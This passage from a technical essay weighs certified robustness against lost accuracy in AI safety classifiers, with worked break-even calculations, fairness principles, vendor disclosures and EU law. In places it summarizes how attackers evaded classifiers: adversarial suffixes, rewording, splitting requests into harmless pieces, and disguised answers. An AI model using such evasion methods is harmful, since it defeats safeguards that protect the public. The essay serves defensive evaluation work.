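In the second row, overall accuracy did not change. If the same class was the worst both times, it gained ten points while the other nine lost about one point each on average. The test used only 50 images per class, so a ten-point gain amounts to five images. The worst class improved in every row, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An older remedy from *To be Robust or to be Fair*, which gives weak classes more weight and larger margins, raised the worst class's accuracy in the second row only from 32% to 34%.

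The method offers little new for a safety classifier with just two labels. The matrix then contains only the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Because the program uses the matrix's largest singular value, it puts all the extra weight on whichever rate is higher, which is reweighting again. To protect a rare kind of harm, the developer would have to give it its own label.

The nearest equivalent for training with worst-case bounds, as in IBP, is Zhang and Evans's cost-sensitive method, which penalises chosen confusions between classes. Xin and colleagues compared it with their own smoothing method, Margin-CS, on one costly confusion between image classes. Both methods certifiably prevented the confusion for more than 92% of the relevant images, but overall accuracy was 61.2% with Zhang and Evans's method and 80.9% with Margin-CS. No published method appears to target the worst class in Lipschitz-limited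 networks.

Worst-class training is failing if a different class becomes the weakest or if the gain appears only on the training data. Shah and colleagues' method can help check this for image classifiers because it scores each class's robustness without retraining or running attacks.

### Smaller radii where classes lie close together

A certified radius that is too large for the gap between two neighbouring classes forces errors in one of them. In the earlier example of a lone harmful request 0.4 away from three benign ones, a target radius of 0.5 meant that missing the harmful request gave a lower training loss. With a target of 0.2, scores of 0.2 and −0.2 satisfy the margin loss exactly, and the classifier labels all four requests correctly. Here the smaller radius reduces the loss people bear, because the missed request had no useful certificate to give up. For requests that the classifier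 would have caught anyway, a smaller radius shifts the loss to the victims of attacks whose size falls between the new radius and the old one.

Image researchers have tried two versions of this. Margin-CS sets separate target radii for the examples whose loss would be serious and for the rest. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) adjusts the robustness target for each input, lowering it where the classifier has little confidence. No published work tests either one on safety classifiers. The second approach could be risky for a rare harm, because low confidence may mean only that the classifier has seen few examples of it.

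The noise level in smoothing is harder to vary. Horváth and colleagues warn that methods that choose it separately for each input often lose their statistical guarantee. An operator could instead run one classifier per category, each with a fixed noise level, and block an input if any of them flags it. The one-sided certificates would then hold, but the system would need more computation and raise more false alarms.

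Some certified radii are small only because the certificate rules out harmless confusions between labels. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels 55% of a request's noisy copies "biological weapons", 35% "cyberattack" and 10% "benign". The usual radius is 0.13, because "cyberattack" is the runner-up. But either harmful label would get the request blocked, so the certificate needs to exclude only "benign". Xin and colleagues define a cost-sensitive radius that excludes only such harmful errors, and here it is 0.35. Merging the two harmful labels before the vote raises the radius to 0.64. Nobody bears a loss, since the verdicts on harmful requests stay the same.

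An auditor can check whether smaller radii still work by translating each category's radius into text edits. If a category's radius no longer covers even one word swap that an attacker would plausibly try, its certificate gives no practical protection.

### More data and larger models

More training data and larger models can reduce the accuracy loss itself, but the operator pays for them. Certified accuracy on images rose steadily with the number of real examples, and larger safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms at equal robustness. Smoothing has to run the model on thousands of noisy copies of an input to certify it, so any increase in the cost of a single run is multiplied by thousands.

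A larger classifier is not always the best use of money. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding a detector of unfamiliar text improved recall more than making the safety classifier 20 times larger. More training data may also stop helping a very simple model. Anthropic's researchers trained their probe on about a quarter of their dataset because further examples brought no improvement.

For a rare harm, developers often have to generate examples with a language model. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) trained detectors of social bias on human-curated data, synthetic data and both. Detectors trained only on human-curated data had extremely high false-alarm rates. Synthetic data lowered these rates, but the human-curated examples held information that the synthetic ones lacked. Compared with Llama Guard 2, the detectors missed less of the harmful text but wrongly flagged more texts that mention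 a biased statement without endorsing it. Developers therefore need to pair synthetic examples of a rare harm with benign examples on the same topic. Otherwise, a detector that catches more of the harm may also wrongly flag more people who discuss the topic legitimately.

These were ordinary detectors, and no published study appears to test whether synthetic examples of rare harms restore recall after certified training. A developer who tries this should hold out a test set of human-written requests. If recall rises on new synthetic requests but not on the human-written ones, the classifier has learned the generator's style.

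## Weighing the costs in a deployment decision

After an audit, a deployer knows how many more unaltered harmful requests a certified classifier would miss and how many more disguised ones it would stop. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often people disguise harmful requests and how they do it.

### The break-even share

Let a be the share of harmful requests that someone has altered in a way the certificates cover, for example by adding a short suffix. Suppose for now that all the others arrive unaltered. Certified training then reduces the number of misses if

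a · (gain in recall under attack) > (1 − a) · (loss of clean recall).

With a gain of G points and a loss of L points, the two sides are equal when a = L/(G + L). The table applies this to two invented cases.

| Category | Clean recall | Recall under attack | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% → 90% | 40% → 70% | 5/(30 + 5) = 14% |
| Rare | 80% → 55% | 30% → 35% | 25/(5 + 25) = 83% |

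Certification is worthwhile in the common category once one in seven harmful requests carries such an alteration, but in the rare category the share must reach five in six. The next table gives the misses per 1,000 harmful requests.

| a | Common, ordinary | Common, certified | Rare, ordinary | Rare, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 | 110 | 225 | 460 |
| 20% | 160 | 140 | 300 | 490 |
| 50% | 325 | 200 | 450 | 550 |
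| 90% | 545 | 280 | 650 | 630 |

The deployer can treat certified recall as the certified classifier's guaranteed minimum recall under attack. The ordinary classifier has no such minimum, so its recall has to be measured with actual attacks, and a stronger attack might lower it. The calculated gain is therefore cautious if attackers are skilled. If they are less skilled than the auditor, the ordinary classifier does better than its test result, and the true gain may be smaller than calculated.

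### Severity and false alarms

If one classifier serves both categories, the deployer has to add up the results. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests include 9,800 of the common kind and 200 of the rare kind, and a is 20% for both. Certification prevents 196 common misses and causes 38 rare ones. It reduces the number of misses but increases total harm if a rare miss is more than about 5.2 times (196/38) as harmful as a common one.

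A deployer could model such weights on a draft Anthropic scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. The deployer could borrow only the idea, because Anthropic gives no exact multiplier and rates techniques rather than single requests. If each level tripled the harm, certification would still reduce total harm when the rare category was one level above the common one, but not when it was two levels above.

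The scale also measures harm against what attackers can already get elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak that helps a model find the Log4Shell software flaw rates as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but zero today, because every scanner detects it. Severity weights therefore need revising as other tools improve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real case in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities that several less capable models could also find.

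False alarms matter too if the certified classifier flags more benign requests. At the 0.05% rate of harmful requests used earlier, a million requests include 500 harmful ones. If all 500 are of the common kind and a is 20%, certification stops ten more of them. If it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it blocks about 1,000 more benign requests. The deployer must then decide whether one miss is worse than 100 false alarms.

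How much a block harms the user depends partly on what happens next. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss. A block can do more harm in automated work. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that blocks in Anthropic's coding tool appeared as errors, which could halt a larger job.

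Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It considered misuse potentially catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

### Why the altered share is hard to estimate

An operator cannot find a, the share of harmful requests that are altered, by looking only at requests its classifier flagged, because that count omits altered requests the classifier missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful requests in the common category are altered, so a is 20%. The ordinary classifier flags 760 of the 800 unaltered requests and 80 of the 200 altered ones. Altered requests then make up 80 of the 840 flagged, or 9.5%. This is below the break-even point of 14%, so the operator would wrongly reject certification.

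Dividing each count by the matching recall corrects the error, giving 80/0.40 = 200 and 760/0.95 = 800. But the 40% recall was measured on the auditor's attacks. If real attackers evade the classifier more often, the corrected estimate is still too low. Red-teaming data cannot show how often they do, because testers alter their requests on purpose.

The share also differs between harms, because someone seeking help with a weapon has a strong reason to disguise the message, while someone writing about suicide in a crisis has little. If a is close to zero for self-harm, certified training brings almost no benefit for that category, and any loss of clean recall is a net loss.

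The estimate must also account for repeated attempts. If a classifier caught each disguised attempt with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, about 97% of attackers would get through at least once in ten tries. But if 70% of harmful requests are certified, attackers fail on those requests however many disguises from the certified set they try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similarly strict test to the company's models, counting a defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts.

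Certification can therefore help more against persistent attackers than single attempts suggest. In the extreme case, retries reduce the ordinary classifier's recall under attack to zero, while the certified classifier keeps 70% recall in the common category and 35% in the rare one. The break-even share then falls to 5/75 (7%) for the common category and 25/60 (42%) for the rare one. Here a should count people, not requests, because one attacker can send thousands of requests.

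### When attackers leave the certified set

Attackers who learn that suffixes no longer work can reword their requests instead. Suppose a share m of the attackers who used to stay within the certified set switch to rewording, and the certified classifier catches 35% of the reworded requests. In the common category, its recall against the whole group falls from 70% to 70 − 35m percent, so its gain over the ordinary classifier's 40% shrinks from 30 points to 30 − 35m points.

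| Attackers who switch | Gain in recall | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 14% |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 29% |
| 75% | 3.75 points | 57% |
| 86% or more | none | never reached |

In the rare category, the gain starts at only five points. If the classifier caught 25% of rewordings there, the gain would disappear once half of the attackers had switched.

Attackers have already evaded classifiers using methods that no small perturbation set would cover. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how testers got past Anthropic's earlier system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. These methods also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A certificate could therefore reduce harm by pushing attackers towards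 methods that give them worse answers, a benefit that recall does not measure.

### Rival principles for distributing losses

Even when a is known, people can disagree about whose losses should count most. At a = 20%, certification raises recall across altered and unaltered requests combined from 84% to 86% in the common category but lowers it from 70% to 51% in the rare one. The table shows the result of applying four principles to these figures.

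| Principle | Common category alone | Rare category alone | One classifier for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Certify | Do not certify | Certify unless a rare miss is over 5.2 times as harmful |
| Strict priority to the worst-off group | Certify | Do not certify | Do not certify |
| Minimum recall of 60% for every group | Certification allowed | Do not certify | Do not certify |
| Equal recall | No comparison to make | No comparison to make | Do not certify, since the gap grows from 14 to 35 points |

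Minimising total harm counts every victim's loss equally, regardless of group. Its weakness is that small gains for a large group can outweigh severe losses for a small one. Here, it would justify losing 19 points of recall for the rare category to gain two for the common one.

Strict priority prevents this by judging each option by its effect on the worst-off group. It can be very demanding, because it rejects a large gain for everyone else to avoid a tiny loss for that group. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a more moderate view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but can still be outweighed. On this view, a deployer could count each loss in the rare category double. If a rare miss were also three times as harmful, the combined weight would be six, and certification would fail.

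Neither form of priority always opposes certification. If 90% of harmful requests were altered, certification would benefit both categories, raising the rare one's recall from 35% to 37%.

It can also be difficult to identify the worst-off group. The group is fairly clear when errors are compared across languages, because a language's speakers bear many of the errors made in it. When errors are compared across kinds of harm, the victims may be anyone, and low recall in one category may still cause little harm if the requests in it are rare and minor.

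A minimum recall is easier to check and explain, but the result depends on where the deployer sets it. The certified classifier would pass at 50%, but at 75% both classifiers would fail on the rare category, and the deployer would have to improve detection or withhold the service. A minimum also doesn't account for the size of a drop in recall. If it were set at 60%, a classifier would fail after falling from 61% to 59% but pass after falling from 95% to 61%.

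Requiring equal recall would give the deployer a reason to look closely at the rare category. But the deployer could also meet the requirement by raising the common category's threshold until recall there fell to 51%. That would cause 3,430 more misses among the 9,800 common requests and protect nobody in the rare category, though benign users would see fewer false alarms. Parfit's levelling down objection applies here, since equality seems to count as an improvement even when it helps no one who was worse off.

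Defenders of equality, such as the philosopher Larry Temkin, reply that equality is one value among several, so a levelled-down outcome can be better in one respect and still worse overall. Equality may also have a practical benefit, since an operator has more reason to fix a failure that affects most of its users. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for equalising error rates level down, and propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead. The narrower gaps between groups in the toxic-comment study could be an example of levelling down.

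In these two cases, the principles conflict only because one classifier has to handle both categories. If the deployer used the certified classifier for the common category and the ordinary one for the rare category, certification would prevent 196 misses and cause none. One way to do this is to block any request that either classifier flags, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### What operators disclose

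*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the most detailed production figures, comparing four of Anthropic's systems. Computing use is relative to the first system in the table, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
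|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier, for production | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The vulnerability rates rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so chance could explain the differences among the last three systems.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as refusals of harmless queries and as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which measured an increase of about 19 refusals across 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

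A low average can also hide large differences between users. The anonymous test put 120 benign MMLU exam questions to Fable 5. The model's safeguards blocked all 15 on school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Even with only 15 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the school biology block rate starts at 80%. The test covered a single configuration, and Anthropic has since changed its biology classifier.

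For later changes, Anthropic often gives a figure for the benefit but not for the loss of accuracy. Its new classifier blocks the Amazon bypass technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags benign coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say how much more. It tells developers that it tuned the safeguards "first for robustness". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 charts block rates on defensive security work and reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 has.

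OpenAI reports a test of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model in September 2026, by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. The system, including its safeguards, refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they do not measure the effect of the classifiers alone.

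These operators' evidence for robustness comes from testing with attacks, and none of them appears to rely on certificates. Anthropic's internal test for Fable 5.1 gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model and feedback on what was blocked. OpenAI used automated attacks and four outside red-teaming companies. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

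The extra compute is one likely reason. The production system in the table adds about 1% to the main model's compute. If randomized smoothing ran that system on 1,000 noisy copies of every request, it would add about ten times the main model's compute. The increase would probably be even larger, because the main model would have to process each noisy copy to produce the activations the probe uses.

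Comparing vendors is also difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, notes that safety classifiers have no common evaluation standard. It ranks classifiers by average F1 score but also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed. It advises buyers to favour the type of error that does less harm to their product. It tests prompts as written, using three datasets, so its results give little indication of how well the classifiers detect disguised prompts.

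### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act applies its main accuracy and robustness requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and Article 13 requires, where appropriate, performance figures for specific groups of people.

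These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A classifier that screens requests to a general chatbot will usually not be high-risk, but it could be part of a high-risk system, for example by filtering the output of a hiring tool. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models with attacks and reduce systemic risks. That duty already applies, and safety classifiers can help meet it.

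A certificate would be good evidence of robustness against the alterations it covers, but it would not satisfy Article 15 on its own, because the article also requires accuracy and protection against other threats, such as tampering with training data. A provider whose certified classifier had lost 25 points of recall for one group would find it harder to argue that the classifier's accuracy was appropriate. The Act does not require a mathematical proof, so a provider could also rely on testing.

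The Digital Services Act covers online services that store or publish users' content, so it applies to classifiers that moderate posts. Whether it applies to chat assistants is less clear. Article 15 requires regular public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by official EU language. Certified recall alone would not meet these requirements because it omits false alarms.

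The breakdown covers Maltese and Irish but not Tamil, Yoruba or Shan. However, the largest platforms must consider linguistic aspects when they assess systemic risks, which could bring in other languages. The EU's Race Equality Directive may also apply. It requires an objective justification for any neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. A deployer that cited a certificate as its justification would have to explain why a less harmful safeguard would not be enough.

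### What a deployer should publish

Users, buyers and regulators need enough information to check the decision. A deployer should publish:

- the perturbation set in plain words, with an example of a covered and an uncovered alteration in each main language, and whether the certificates protect one verdict or both
- false-alarm rates by language, subject and style of request, next to those of an ordinary classifier, with the number of texts behind each figure
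- clean recall and certified recall at those false-alarm rates, including the largest loss in any group
- the estimated share of altered requests, how the deployer obtained it, and the break-even share for each category
- the severity weights and any minimum recall that guided the decision
- what happens after a block, who pays for it and how a user can challenge it
- the added computing cost and delay
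- the date and version of the classifier, with new figures after each update.

Publishing exact recall for each category may help attackers, since it would show them which category is weakest. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report for this reason. A deployer can give the full figures to a regulator or outside auditor and publish only ranges. This concern hardly applies to false-alarm rates, from which users mostly learn how often the service will wrongly block them.

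The deployer should also describe what the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic has done this for cybersecurity, with a list that runs from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. A programmer whose debugging request triggers the classifier can tell from the list that the block was an error, and outside researchers can use it to measure how often such errors occur.
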